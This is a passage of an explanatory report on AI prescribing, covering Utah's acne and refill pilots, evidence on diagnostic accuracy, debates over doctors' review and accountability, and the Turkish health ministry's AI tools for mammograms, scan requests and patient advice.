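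Three clinicians also compared AMIE's plans with the treating doctors' plans, without knowing who wrote which. They found no significant difference in the appropriateness or safety of the treatment, but the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

The supervising doctors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but by the same rule of thumb, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. They were meant to step in only when there was danger, and they corrected ordinary errors with the patient afterwards. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, and the researchers left out pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

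Most importantly, AMIE did not prescribe, and neither the patients nor their doctors saw its management plans. But the doctors read the conversation and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, which may have influenced their own diagnosis and, in turn, the final diagnosis in the record. The study provides much more direct support for using AI to prepare for a visit than for using it to replace one.

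*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared primary care doctors with an "AI co-clinician" and with GPT-Realtime, OpenAI's voice model, in 120 telehealth encounters split into four groups of 30. The doctors scored 90.0% for the quality of their management plans, and the AI co-clinician scored 81.7%. For their lists of possible diagnoses, they scored 84.2% and 73.3%. GPT-Realtime did worse than both. With only 30 encounters per group, the true gaps between the doctors and the co-clinician could be noticeably smaller or larger.

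Some of the AI co-clinician's largest deficits were in taking medical histories and checking that patients had understood. The first weakness may matter less for Nolla, because a fixed questionnaire can include questions about pregnancy and allergies for every patient, while a chatbot may omit them in an open conversation. But it's hard to follow up on a strange answer with a questionnaire.

Both studies covered a broad range of complaints, a harder task than assessing acne alone, and both used AI systems that newer ones may have surpassed. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how often Nolla's software will be right, but their designs show what Nolla could measure. For example, Nolla contacts its patients every week, so it could fairly easily look up their diagnoses eight weeks later.

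### Grading acne from photographs

In an older study of 69 patients, dermatologists' assessments of acne from smartphone photographs agreed well with assessments made in person, Dermatology Times reported. The corresponding author worked for the company developing the platform. The result supports Nolla's decision to use images, but it does not show that software reads them as well as a dermatologist does.

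The way the photograph is taken can also introduce errors. *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (2026) cites earlier research that found that lighting, distance, the angle of the face and the camera's colours can bias grading by both people and machines. The phone's operating system can also affect the result. Leah's score of 3.1 leaves some margin below the cut-off of 3.5, but if someone scores 3.4 in the bathroom and 3.6 by the window, whether the AI may prescribe depends on the lighting.

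The least reassuring result concerns severe acne. *LENS-GRF* (2026) describes a model that finds acne spots in photographs and uses them to estimate severity. In one test group, the model identified only two of the 25 people with the most severe grade. When the researchers replaced its detections with spots that dermatologists had marked by hand, it still identified only five of the 25 with one dermatologist's marks and seven with another's.

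This was a research model with a different grading scale, and Nolla's software may be far better. The failure is still relevant because the acne pilot depends on recognising severe acne and referring those patients to a doctor. Severe cases are usually scarce in training data, so a model can do well on average but badly on them. Nolla should publish how many severe cases its software catches, separately from its overall agreement rate.

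The dermatologists in that study also differed in how many spots they marked. One averaged about 22 per photograph and another about 13. They might still have agreed on the grade or the treatment, because severity grades depend on more than a count. But a model trained on one doctor's marks learns to mark spots the way that doctor does.

A common solution is to use several graders. For *VL-AcneSeg* (2026), three dermatologists independently graded patients from Seoul National University Hospital on the Investigator Global Assessment, the scale Utah uses for its cut-off. The majority decided, and if all three disagreed, they discussed the case until they reached agreement. This gives a more reliable reference than a doctor who approves or rejects the AI's proposal. But only four of the 22 visits in the internal test set were severe, too few to show much about the cases that most need a doctor.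 The hospital also took the photographs with proper cameras under standard conditions, while Nolla's patients scan their own faces at home.

### Different skin tones

Redness, a main sign of inflamed acne, is harder to see on dark skin. Dark skin is also more likely to keep dark marks after a spot heals, and software could misclassify them as active acne. A model trained mainly on images of light skin may therefore underestimate inflammation in some patients and overcount spots in others.

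The research reviewed here does not establish how large this problem is. The 258 patients in *VL-AcneSeg* were all of Korean ethnicity, and the hospital did not routinely record their skin type. Most Koreans have types III or IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun, so the results may not apply to very light or very dark skin. A review of AI in dermatology covered by Dermatology Times found that diagnostic tools caught about 85% to 97% of suspicious skin lesions, but these overall figures can hide poorer results on some skin tones.

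Searches found no results for Nolla's software broken down by skin tone, and the pilot is unlikely to provide them soon. If five of the first 100 patients have very dark skin and the doctors accept all five prescriptions, the true acceptance rate for this group could still be well below 60%. Even if the AI got all five wrong, the overall acceptance rate would hardly change.

### What patients leave out

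Patients also make mistakes when they describe their own condition. Dermatology Times quoted a clinician, Bronfenbrenner, whose patient arrived with a printout from Google's Gemini chatbot. The patient had uploaded close-up photographs and called the rash itchy, and the chatbot diagnosed eczema and recommended a steroid cream. The patient actually had shingles, which needed an antiviral medicine. This is a single anecdote about a general chatbot. Nolla's app scans the whole face from five angles, so it should be less vulnerable to misleading close-ups.

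The appendix of the Doctronic study has a more useful example, which allows a direct comparison of what the AI and a clinician learned from the same patient. A 66-year-old woman with a white coating in her throat told the AI about three regular medicines and reported no recent changes. The clinician learned that she had taken Flagyl, an antibiotic, the week before. Antibiotics can cause thrush, the fungal infection she had. The AI had suspected thrush anyway, so the omission did no harm.

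The same kind of omission could matter more in an acne case. A patient may not mention a steroid cream because they bought it without a prescription, although steroids can cause a rash that looks like acne. They may also not know yet that they are pregnant. But patients may answer embarrassing questions more honestly on a careful questionnaire than with a doctor.

If the reviewing doctors see only the same answers and images as the AI, agreement rates won't show when information is missing. The doctors would make the same mistake and approve the prescription, and the case would count as a success.

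### The outside evaluators

Utah announced partnerships with outside evaluators on 5 October 2026, but searches did not find the names of the auditing firms. Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health have agreed to test AI tools for the state, but it is unclear whether either will evaluate Nolla's.

Nolla's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets the company share data with third-party auditors whom the office has vetted. The stated purposes include "statistical validation", which should mean checking whether the company has calculated its agreement rates and other figures correctly. The office promises to verify the key figures in the companies' monthly reports, starting with those on safety, in addition to having the decision logs and hard stops checked.

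An audit of this kind can uncover false or selective reporting. For example, auditors should be able to tell from the logs if Nolla left rejected prescriptions out of its agreement rate. The audit is less suited to finding a wrong diagnosis that both the AI and the reviewing doctors accepted.

Privacy rules may make that even harder. Nolla is allowed to give auditors data on individual patients only after removing identifying information, and the standard American method requires companies to remove full-face photographs. Auditors might therefore receive a severity score without the photograph it was based on. Cropped images would help, as would a separate group of patients who agree to let outside dermatologists see their photographs. Better still, those dermatologists could examine some of the patients in person, without knowing what the AI had prescribed.

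## Should AI prescribe without prior review by a doctor?

Perhaps AI should be allowed to prescribe mild medicines for a narrow condition without a doctor's prior review, but the evidence that Utah and Nolla have published does not yet support this. Supporters of the acne pilot are right that many people struggle to see a doctor, but they have not shown that removing prior approval would help much, because an online doctor can already approve an acne prescription within the hour. Better accuracy figures would answer the safety objection raised by doctors' organisations, but not their objection that an accountable person should make the decision.

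### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, has criticised AI prescribing since Utah announced its first pilot. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) in January that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack "appropriate physician oversight", and that medicine is also "about judgment, context, and accountability". In a separate statement reported in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), he warned that AI without a doctor's input "poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike".

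Both statements concerned Doctronic's refills, and searches found no statement from Whyte about the acne pilot. He came close to addressing it in *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference* (Southwick, 2026), an interview published on 18 November. He objected to people who want AI to supply both the diagnosis and the treatment plan so that the patient need not see a doctor. That is a fair description of how Nolla's app works. But he also praised tools that help doctors find tumours, and said doctors who use AI might replace those who don't.

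The AMA's delegates adopted a policy on AI at their annual meeting in June. According to Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the association will lobby for laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI, including AI that prescribes. Such tools would need auditable safety data and would have to work "at the direction of the treating physician". The acne pilot would fail that last condition even in its first stage, because the two doctors who check Leah's prescription review a decision the software has already made.

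The AMA also holds that AI cannot have a physician's licence, as stated in the title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. Yet *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) describes a framework, published by the AMA in October, that makes AI's clinical authority depend on evidence. These positions are hard to reconcile. Good results from Utah should eventually change the AMA's position if evidence can earn AI more authority, but not if a doctor must always direct treatment. An AMA policy reproduced in a 2026 resolution also ties oversight to the risk of harm, which would justify lighter rules for an acne cream than for a blood thinner.

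The AMA has a financial interest, since its members earn their living from work that licensing laws reserve for them. Whyte may still be right, but that interest is a reason to ask the association, as well as the companies, for evidence.

The American College of Physicians, which has 163,000 members, asked for less, urging Utah's Medical Licensing Board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. Searches found no position on the acne pilot from a dermatologists' association or a group that represents people with acne.

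### Mello's analysis in JAMA Health Forum

Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford University, assessed the Doctronic pilot more sympathetically in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, published in JAMA Health Forum on 19 March (Mello, 2026). She wrote that the problems behind the pilot are real. Many patients cannot easily reach or afford a doctor, and she expected rural shortages and cuts to public health coverage to make this worse. Doctors are not paid for renewals that patients request by email, and many long-term prescriptions hardly change. Mello concluded that the pilot deserved careful analysis, "not dismissal out of hand".

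According to Stanford Law School's summary of the article, she also found that there was little evidence before launch of how well the system worked, and no plan to evaluate it independently afterwards or to publish Doctronic's own findings. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Automatic renewal could also mean that patients miss a check-up, because doctors use an expiring prescription to bring people in and look for other problems.

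Utah has since added outside checks of the data and banned such disclaimers in Nolla's contract. But no patient numbers have been published, so her complaint about transparency still applies.

Losing the check-up matters less for acne, because most people who use Nolla's app are not replacing a regular appointment. Still, an acne visit may be the only time in a year that a healthy 27-year-old sees a doctor.

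### Waiting times and cost

Nolla says its program will close "the access gap" by sparing patients the wait and expense of seeing a dermatologist, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Doctronic puts the typical wait at four to six weeks in *Can an AI Doctor Prescribe Acne Medication?*, an article on its website. That figure is plausible, but Doctronic sells an alternative to seeing a dermatologist, and searches found no independent figure for Utah.

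The same article contains the best argument against removing the doctor. It describes online acne services in which the AI takes a few minutes, a doctor's consultation takes 15 to 30 minutes, and the patient can collect the medicine that day. If that is accurate, AI with a doctor already eliminates almost the whole wait, and removing the doctor saves perhaps another half hour.

Nolla also saves patients less money than it appears to. Its subscription costs $4.99 a month, or about $60 a year, while a video visit with a Doctronic doctor costs $39. A patient who needs one prescription with refills would pay more to Nolla after eight months. The subscription does include weekly check-ins and messages to a doctor, so the services aren't identical. Both should cost an uninsured patient much less than a visit to a dermatologist's office.

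Supporters of the refill pilots cite far larger numbers. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, said that Americans' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year and costs $100 billion, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. He attributed about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, which would be 37,500 deaths and $30 billion. But his examples of friction included patients who cannot afford the medicine, and a faster renewal does not lower its price. A refill bot can help only with the other kinds of friction, and he did not estimate how much of the 30% they account for.

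The state told Medical Economics (2026) that renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity. However "activity" is defined, Nolla's first prescriptions fall in the other 20%, and untreated mild acne isn't fatal. These figures therefore don't support the acne pilot. Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen asked in the New England Journal of Medicine whether even the refill pilot addresses "a clinically meaningful problem"; Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah* reproduces the passage.

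Improving access is a good reason to offer acne care online, but it is a reason to drop prior approval only if doctors are too scarce or too expensive to approve each case.

### Doctors' time

Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of AI Policy, wants AI to take over tasks routine enough for it to do safely. Keeping health workers in their jobs is also one of his priorities, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Access, rural healthcare and work retention are priorities* (2026). The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in the autumn that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care, according to Landi's *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (2026). That range is best read as an upper limit on what AI might take over now, since being able to perform a task doesn't mean AI can do it safely with nobody checking.

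The acne pilot will initially use more of doctors' time than it saves. The first 500 prescriptions take 600 reviews, because two doctors check each of the first 100. If each prescription would otherwise take one doctor's decision, Nolla would offset the 100 extra reviews after a little over 110 third-stage prescriptions, not counting escalations and messages from patients.

It is less certain that harder cases benefit. Whyte told Southwick that he had not heard of any doctor who gained more time with patients after a health system introduced AI tools, and that they "were just given other tasks." His evidence is anecdotal and concerns tools that assist doctors, such as note-writing software. If people with mild acne stop booking dermatologists, their appointments can go to people with suspicious moles, even if dermatologists work the same hours. But this frees appointments only if Nolla's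 patients would otherwise have booked a dermatologist, and many would probably have bought something at a pharmacy instead.

### Could a doctor's review make care worse?

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and his co-authors went further than Utah's officials in an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA on 17 August. They argued that generative AI matches or beats doctors at five kinds of medical thinking, including choosing treatments, and that keeping a human in the loop may lead to worse results because, for example, a doctor might overrule a correct decision. They also warned that doctors who rely on AI lose their skills, and expected better-than-human autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030, according to Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

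Whyte answered by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, and called medicine "an art". Chest pain in an emergency room is very different from mild acne, and neither remark addresses the claim about results. A better reply is that the argument depends on how good the particular system is. Nolla has published no evidence that its software chooses acne treatments better than the doctors who review its choices. Until it does, Emanuel's argument supports testing whether review helps, but gives little support for ending it.

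### Mild medicines and missed conditions

According to ABC News, Nolla said it started with acne because treatment is "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence". American rules support this. Since 2016, pharmacies have sold adapalene gel, a close relative of tretinoin, without a prescription. Adults can already buy it without being assessed, whereas Nolla assesses patients with a questionnaire and a face scan. This is probably the best argument for letting the AI prescribe alone.

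It does not cover the whole formulary, which includes the antibiotic clindamycin. Using clindamycin alone on the skin for months encourages resistant bacteria, so treatment guidelines advise combining it with benzoyl peroxide. Software with fixed treatment pathways could follow that advice more reliably than a busy doctor, if Nolla built it into the pathways.

Some critics' examples don't apply well to the pilots. TechSpot described a man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide on ChatGPT's advice and developed a psychiatric disorder, but Nolla's acne software can only choose among eight creams and gels. Axios reported a fear that people with an addiction would trick a refill bot, but the pilots exclude controlled substances.

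Nolla's scan covers only the face, while a physical examination could reveal more serious problems. In an adult woman, acne with irregular periods and unusual hair growth can be a sign of polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder that can affect fertility and raise the risk of diabetes. A dermatologist might ask about these symptoms, and might also notice a changing mole on the patient's back or that the patient is deeply distressed about their skin.

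However, a doctor on a video call would miss the mole too, and a questionnaire can include a question about periods. Most of this loss comes from treating patients remotely, whether or not a doctor approves the prescription. A doctor's prior review would help mainly if the doctor asked Leah something she hadn't been asked in the app.

### Is a live pilot the only way to learn?

Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive that his office is "pro trying things and finding what works" rather than for or against AI. He wants to learn from the pilots what future rules should contain, including how to keep a human in the loop.

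Utah could measure the accuracy of Nolla's software without letting it prescribe alone or relaxing any licensing rule. The software and a doctor could assess the same patients separately, with only the doctor's prescriptions going to the pharmacy. Public Citizen (2026) has good reason to demand this kind of evidence before AI prescribes alone.

But such a study could not show whether patients report side effects when no doctor was involved, or whether doctors who review cases a week later find mistakes in time. On those questions, Boyd is right that someone has to try it. Other states can learn from this only if Utah publishes the results.

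### When the seller decides who needs treatment

Nolla earns money from people who subscribe to its acne treatment, and its software decides whether they need that treatment. Someone with two small spots might do just as well with a supermarket product, but Nolla would lose a subscriber by telling them so. None of the hard stops the state has given as examples would prevent Nolla from prescribing for acne too mild to need a prescription.

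Dermatologists have a similar conflict, because many earn more when patients come back. They do risk losing their licence, though that would rarely happen for overtreating mild acne. The larger difference is that a doctor who prescribes too readily affects only their own patients, while a small change in Nolla's software would affect every user at once.

Axios reported that Pavelle answered the Medical Licensing Board's charge of financial motives by pointing to the safeguards and to doctors' review in the first phase. Review by doctors reduces the danger, but less so when the company chooses the doctors. In June, the AMA's delegates adopted a policy against corporate control of medicine. Marta Van Beek, an AMA trustee, said medical decisions should stay with doctors "rather than corporate interests", according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards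 in coverage*.

Utah's ban on selling patient data and its rules on advertising remove some temptations, but Nolla still has an incentive to approve prescriptions too readily. One unnecessary subscription earns it little at $4.99 a month. It probably has more to gain from a record of high approval and few refusals, which would help it win permission for other medicines.

### A doctor responsible in name only

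Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) described human review as "episodic rather than continuous" once doctors check only monthly samples.

Senior hospital doctors already answer for trainees' decisions without repeating every examination. But they can question trainees and withdraw their duties, and the trainees are also accountable. A doctor who lends their licence to Nolla's software can do much less. If the doctor cannot inspect how the software scored a face, or switch it off, their signature does little more than make the prescription valid.

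Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not worked out who is liable, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance written for AI, which should help an injured patient get paid but does not establish who made the decision.

The problem also affects pharmacists. Associations of doctors and pharmacists said in response to the Doctronic pilot that AI "should NOT be making care decisions", according to Mello. The law firm Quarles asked how a pharmacist's duty to check a prescription applies when AI made the decision, and whether pharmacies will be able to tell that it did. A pharmacist who sees only a doctor's name may assume that the doctor knows the patient, and be less inclined to question an odd choice. But some pharmacists in Utah told the state that the refill service was convenient.

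### From acne to infections

By May, Gerke, Parikh and Cohen had warned that the refill pilot could lead to "autonomous initial prescribing". Utah allowed such prescribing in October. The state had signed its agreement on psychiatric refills in March, also before publishing patient numbers from the first pilot.

More proposals are likely. Boyd named pink eye and urinary tract infections as examples of routine diagnoses AI might make. Pavelle suggested strep throat and recurrent urinary infections, and said expansion to other states was "in the works", according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

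Like acne, those conditions are common and doctors often treat them by a set protocol, but mistakes do harm much faster. Apparent pink eye in a contact lens wearer may be an infection of the cornea, which can damage sight within days. A urinary infection can spread to the kidneys and the blood. Weekly review after the fact is reasonable for acne, where a wrong cream usually causes some weeks of irritation, but it would often come too late for a kidney infection. A good record with acne would therefore be weak evidence that AI can safely prescribe for the next condition on the list.

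Utah can refuse, and it has already set some sensible limits. TechRepublic reported that Legion Health's psychiatric service may not renew lithium, which is poisonous at doses not far above the useful one, or any medicine that needs new laboratory tests. Gerke and her colleagues accepted that automatic renewals might help "in narrowly defined clinical contexts", according to the University of Illinois College of Law. Doctronic's list is much broader than that, and *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (2026), an article in JAMA, pointed out that it even includes corticosteroids.

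### What data could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts, and Utah could ask the companies for the figures that would decide them.

| Dispute | Useful figure |
|---|---|
| Does a doctor's prior review improve care? | How often outside dermatologists, not told who chose what, prefer the doctor's choice when doctors overruled the AI |
| Does the pilot reach people without care? | Share of patients who had no doctor or prescription treatment in the past year, with rural patients counted separately |
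| Does it free dermatologists for other patients? | Waiting times in Utah before and after |
| Does Nolla treat people who don't need it? | Share of applicants with almost clear skin who receive a prescription |
| Does later review work? | Number of days until a doctor finds a mistake, compared with when harm began |

Accuracy data can't settle who should answer for a medical decision. Suppose Nolla's software proved more accurate than the average dermatologist. Someone who cares mainly about results would let it prescribe, with insurance to pay for the remaining mistakes. Others would still object because they think a patient is owed a person who has weighed their case, can explain the choice and can lose a licence over it. Whyte's word "accountability" and the AMA's refusal to license AI both reflect this second view.

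Both views are reasonable, but the third stage of the acne pilot doesn't fully satisfy either. It requires trust in the software's results before they are public, and it puts a doctor's name on decisions the doctor may not have considered. Utah could fix the second problem now by requiring each prescription to state that Nolla's software chose the treatment and whether a doctor had reviewed it, so that Leah and her pharmacist would know whom to ask.

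## What does AI do in Turkish health care now?

The Turkish Ministry of Health uses AI mainly to help radiologists read medical images and to tell patients which clinic they need. None of the tools its officials have described prescribes medicines or makes a final diagnosis. Ritmik, an AI assistant that reads a patient's own health record, is due to open by the end of 2026.

### The national health record

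Ritmik draws on e-Nabız ("e-pulse"), the ministry's national electronic personal health record. Health Minister Memişoğlu said e-Nabız holds 13 billion digital examination records, Anadolu Ajansı reported. That is about 150 for every person in Turkey. The ministry's wider system stores 6.7 billion prescriptions and the images from 1.2 billion scans and X-rays.

Memişoğlu recalled that patients used to carry papers and scans from one doctor to the next and repeat their history at every visit. Doctors can now open this information on screen.

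These figures measure the size of the archive, not how many people use it. Şuayıp Birinci, the deputy health minister, said 86 million people now have Ritmik as an assistant, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *"Ritmik" 86 milyon vatandaşın kişisel sağlık asistanı olacak*. That is roughly Turkey's whole population, so the figure reflects whom the ministry wants to reach rather than how many people log in.

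### What the minister said in 2026

Memişoğlu gave his figures on 26 November at HIMSS Eurasia, a health technology conference in Antalya. He said the ministry wanted to use AI to make its huge store of data "smart". His main example was METRA, the system that helps doctors read mammograms. He also mentioned work on a Turkish ultrasound device with AI, swallowable capsules that photograph the gut, and diagnostic kits. All of these would give doctors more information.

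In July the minister spoke to trainee district governors about AI-supported inspection, according to Haber's *Bakan Memişoğlu hedefi açıkladı! Sağlıkta 10 yılda 50 milyar dolarlık ihracat vizyonu* (2026). The Turkish word was *denetim*, which normally means checking whether institutions follow the rules. The October headlines about Utah used a different word, *muayene*.

### Reading mammograms

Women aged 40 to 69 can have a free mammogram every two years at 468 fixed and 56 mobile centres. The centres screen more than 3,000 women a day, according to *MM Tarama Projemize Kamu Dijital Dönüşüm Kategorisinde Birincilik Ödülü*, the Ministry of Health's announcement of an award for the programme. Radiologists elsewhere read the images online.

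Özgür Sezer, the ministry's director general for health information systems, told parliament's research commission on AI in February 2025 that the software sorts each mammogram by BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use for breast images (minutes in TBMM, *Tutanak Dergisi*, 2025). Category 1 means normal, 2 benign, 4 suspicious and 5 very probably cancer. Category 0 means the images are inconclusive and the woman needs more tests. Sezer did not list category 3, "probably benign".

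Suppose a 52-year-old woman has a mammogram and the AI puts it in category 4. The system sends her images to two radiologists the same day instead of leaving them in the queue. If the radiologists also find the result suspicious, the screening system books her an appointment with a general surgeon. The software moves her up the queue and makes the booking without a person, but the radiologists still decide what the images show, and the surgeon decides what to do about it.

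If the AI misses Emine's tumour, a radiologist should still read her mammogram, but later than if the AI had flagged it. The danger is that the radiologist will look less carefully because there was no warning.

METRA had analysed more than 330,000 examinations by July 2026, according to the minister. That is about 110 days of screening at 3,000 examinations a day, so the AI either started recently or covers only part of the programme.

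### How accurate is the mammogram AI?

Sezer told the commission that the software was about 92% accurate. The president's Digital Transformation Office had built a first version in 2021 from 10,000 labelled images, and the ministry developed it further with 193,000 of its own. The next speaker mentioned METRA by name and said Sezer had already covered the project, though Sezer had not used that name.

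The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the ministry counted as a correct answer. As with Nolla's agreement rate, a high overall score can hide failures in the rare cases that matter most, here the women with cancer. If 8% of the 330,000 examinations ended up in the wrong category, that would be about 26,000 women, though many of those mistakes might be harmless, such as confusing "normal" with "benign".

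Sezer explained why the type of error matters. Even if the software wrongly clears only one person in a thousand, he said, nobody can undo the damage when that person turns out to have cancer a month later.

Searches found no published study of METRA's accuracy, but there is Turkish research on similar software. Koç, Karakaş and colleagues published a set of mammograms from the national screening programme, with BI-RADS labels, in *MammosighTR* (2025). Azgınoğlu used these mammograms to compare several kinds of AI model in *A Comparative Benchmark of Deep Learning Architectures for AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Detection* (2026). The ministry could test METRA on the same images and publish the score, provided the software had not been trained on them.

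Another study, *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* (2024), applied AI to 5,136 mammograms from 4,282 women in a ten-year screening programme in which two people read each image. The researchers' own summary, ESR's *AI exhibits high sensitivity and specificity in breast cancer screening program*, gives an "area under the curve" of 90%, meaning that if you pick one woman with cancer and one without at random, the AI gives the woman with cancer the higher risk score nine times out of ten.

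The AI uses a threshold to turn its scores into a yes or no. At the threshold the researchers chose, it found 72% of cancers. A lower threshold would find more, but it would also send more healthy women for further tests. Software with these results could be useful as an extra reader but poor as the only one. The summary does not name the software, so METRA may be better or worse.

In *Clinical Application of AI in Mammography*, Yilmaz, Seker and colleagues recruited 1,063 patients at one centre and compared an AI's risk scores with the assessments of five radiologists with different levels of experience. Their design would suit METRA well.

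### Brain scans, heart traces and teeth

The ministry had 11 AI projects of its own in early 2025, according to Sezer. The one closest to launch looked for bleeding in CT scans of the brain. It would mark any bleeding before the radiologist wrote the report. This could save time, because doctors treat a stroke caused by bleeding very differently from one caused by a clot.

Other projects were at an earlier stage:

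- software that looks for possible tumours in chest CT scans and points them out to a radiologist
- software that looks for abnormalities in ECGs, the electrical traces of the heart
- software that finds decay, fillings and root canal treatments on dental X-rays, which the ministry had piloted only in Eskişehir
- software that looks for signs of brain death on MRI scans of patients in a deep coma and alerts the organ transplant coordinator

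The last of these is the most sensitive. Sezer said that even after an alert, a transplant would still depend on confirmed brain death, the patient's wishes and the family's consent. But a false alert could bring a transplant coordinator into a case too early, so this tool needs a very low rate of false alerts.

In the dental project, dentists were marking the same X-rays as the software so the ministry could compare the results. Sezer said the ministry would not put such tools into general use until they had done well in clinical tests. He gave an accuracy figure only for mammograms.

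### Advice for patients

The ministry's symptom guide, *Neyim Var?* ("What's wrong with me?"), went online in November 2021, and a new version followed in June 2022. Patients enter their complaints, and the program suggests which kind of doctor to see. It began with fixed rules, and the ministry later added machine learning. A wrong suggestion will often only waste an appointment, but it could do real harm if it leads someone having a heart attack to book a visit to a stomach specialist.

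Ritmik is expected to do much more. Memişoğlu spoke in November as if it were already working, but Birinci said a day later that it would open by the end of the year, with a fuller version by the end of February. It will review the test results in a user's e-Nabız record, point out changes and give advice. Birinci's examples included telling someone to have a particular test and warning them that their medicine makes skin more sensitive on sunny days. Users will also be able to describe a complaint, learn which specialty to choose and get a message when an appointment becomes free, according to Haberler's *HIMSS Avrasya konferansı Antalya'da başladı, e-Nabız'ı Ritmik güçlendirecek* (2026).

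This advice goes straight to the patient, so no doctor can catch a mistake first. The patient would normally still need a doctor to order the test or change the medicine. The greater risk is that someone Ritmik does not warn may be falsely reassured and decide not to see a doctor.

The quality of the advice will depend on the medical rules behind it. When Sezer described the planned assistant in 2025, he said it could consider a person's total use of paracetamol, and that more than four kilograms over a lifetime causes serious organ failure. The usual safety limit for adults is four grams a day, and doctors do not use a lifetime limit like that. Sezer was speaking off the cuff, but a similar error in Ritmik could reach millions of people.

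The ministry does not let health data leave its own network, so it cannot simply connect a commercial chatbot to patients' records. Sezer said the ministry needs a model that runs on its own servers and understands everyday Turkish phrases such as *böğrüm ağrıyor* ("my side hurts").

Still, many people will ask a chatbot about their health whether or not Ritmik exists. Fatih Dönmez, who chairs the commission, told the meeting that he had asked two chatbots about a headache. Both suggested things to try at home, and one mentioned paracetamol. Neither had access to a record of his other medicines. Ritmik would have an advantage because it could check e-Nabız for them.

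### Checking doctors' requests for scans

RADİS is a tool for doctors. When a doctor orders a CT or MRI scan, it checks the patient's details and suggests a better option if it finds one. It can also score the options, for example giving one scan nine points and another five.

Hakkı Muammer Karakaş, who heads TÜYZE, the state institute for health data and AI, told the commission that 48% of requests for scans in Turkey were wrong and 10% were unnecessary. Turkey does 50 million CT and MRI scans a year, so that makes five million unnecessary ones. He expected RADİS to save 1.7 billion lira a year by preventing them. Bilkent City Hospital in Ankara was piloting RADİS at the time, and TÜYZE later announced a technical launch at the 2025 HIMSS Eurasia conference.

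Karakaş described RADİS as advice, but attaching a score to it can pressure doctors to follow it. If hospital managers compared doctors by their points, some doctors might stop ordering scans they thought patients needed. The ministry should therefore publish how often doctors reject the software's suggestions and how often they turn out to be right.

### Does any tool decide alone?

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides | Role of the AI |
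|---|---|---|---|---|
| METRA | Mammograms | Suspicious areas and a risk category | Radiologists | Advises a doctor |
| Stroke detection | CT scans of the brain | Marked areas of bleeding | Radiologist | Advises a doctor |
| RADİS | A doctor's request for a scan | A suggested scan and a score | The doctor who ordered it | Advises a doctor |
| *Neyim Var?* | Symptoms | A medical specialty | Patient | Informs a patient |
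| Ritmik (planned) | The e-Nabız record and symptoms | Warnings and suggestions | Patient, then a doctor | Informs and advises a patient |

None of these AI tools makes the final medical decision. Karakaş placed Turkey at the third of five levels of automation, where a doctor and an AI both read an image and the AI shows the doctor what it found. At an earlier level, the AI ran in the background without showing doctors its results, so that developers could find out how often it was wrong. The fourth and fifth levels would bring full automation, which he said would require new legislation.

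The officials did not describe any AI that writes, renews or checks a doctor's prescriptions. The closest thing is Ritmik's planned guidance on drug interactions, which is for patients. Memişoğlu said in November that the ministry had renewed medical reports without a hospital visit for 995,000 people who were over 80 or fully dependent on care. He did not attribute this to AI, and a rule change could make it possible without AI.

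### Why automation could be attractive

Karakaş said Turkey carries out more CT and MRI scans per head than any other country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 50 million scans a year are more than one for every two people. Memişoğlu's figures also suggest that radiologists do not read many of the images. The archive has 632 million reports for 1.2 billion imaging examinations, or about one for every two. Many of the examinations without reports are probably X-rays that the doctor who ordered them looked at without anyone writing a report.

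Prescriptions are another large burden, with 2.1 million a day in the ministry's system, or almost nine per person a year. Turkey has also long had among the fewest doctors per head in the OECD, with a little over two per 1,000 people in the early 2020s. Appointments are so scarce that the ministry is trying to predict which patients will miss theirs, so that clinics can offer extra slots.

Karakaş used the shortage to argue for more automation. He said emergency departments take huge numbers of chest and bone X-rays every evening and cannot find doctors to read them all. He pointed to a French company, Gleamer, whose reports he said no longer needed a doctor's approval. His own project, RADİS, is a more cautious solution. If it prevents five million unnecessary scans, radiologists will have more time for the rest.

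### What Turkish doctors think

A search found no statement on AI from the Turkish Medical Association, the national professional body for doctors, though it may well have taken a position. *Sağlık Hizmetlerinde Yapay Zeka* (Yorgancıoğlu Tarcan and Sebik, 2024), an article in a Turkish medical history journal, called for controls on AI because of unreliable diagnoses and because it is unclear who is legally responsible for errors.

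Doctors at the commission's meeting disagreed about how far automation should go. Halit Yerebakan, a heart surgeon and member of parliament, called full automation in every area of life a utopian dream. He wanted AI to speed up doctors' work without replacing them. Karakaş also said the aim was to free doctors from routine work, but he was certain that humans would eventually stop reading ordinary chest X-rays.

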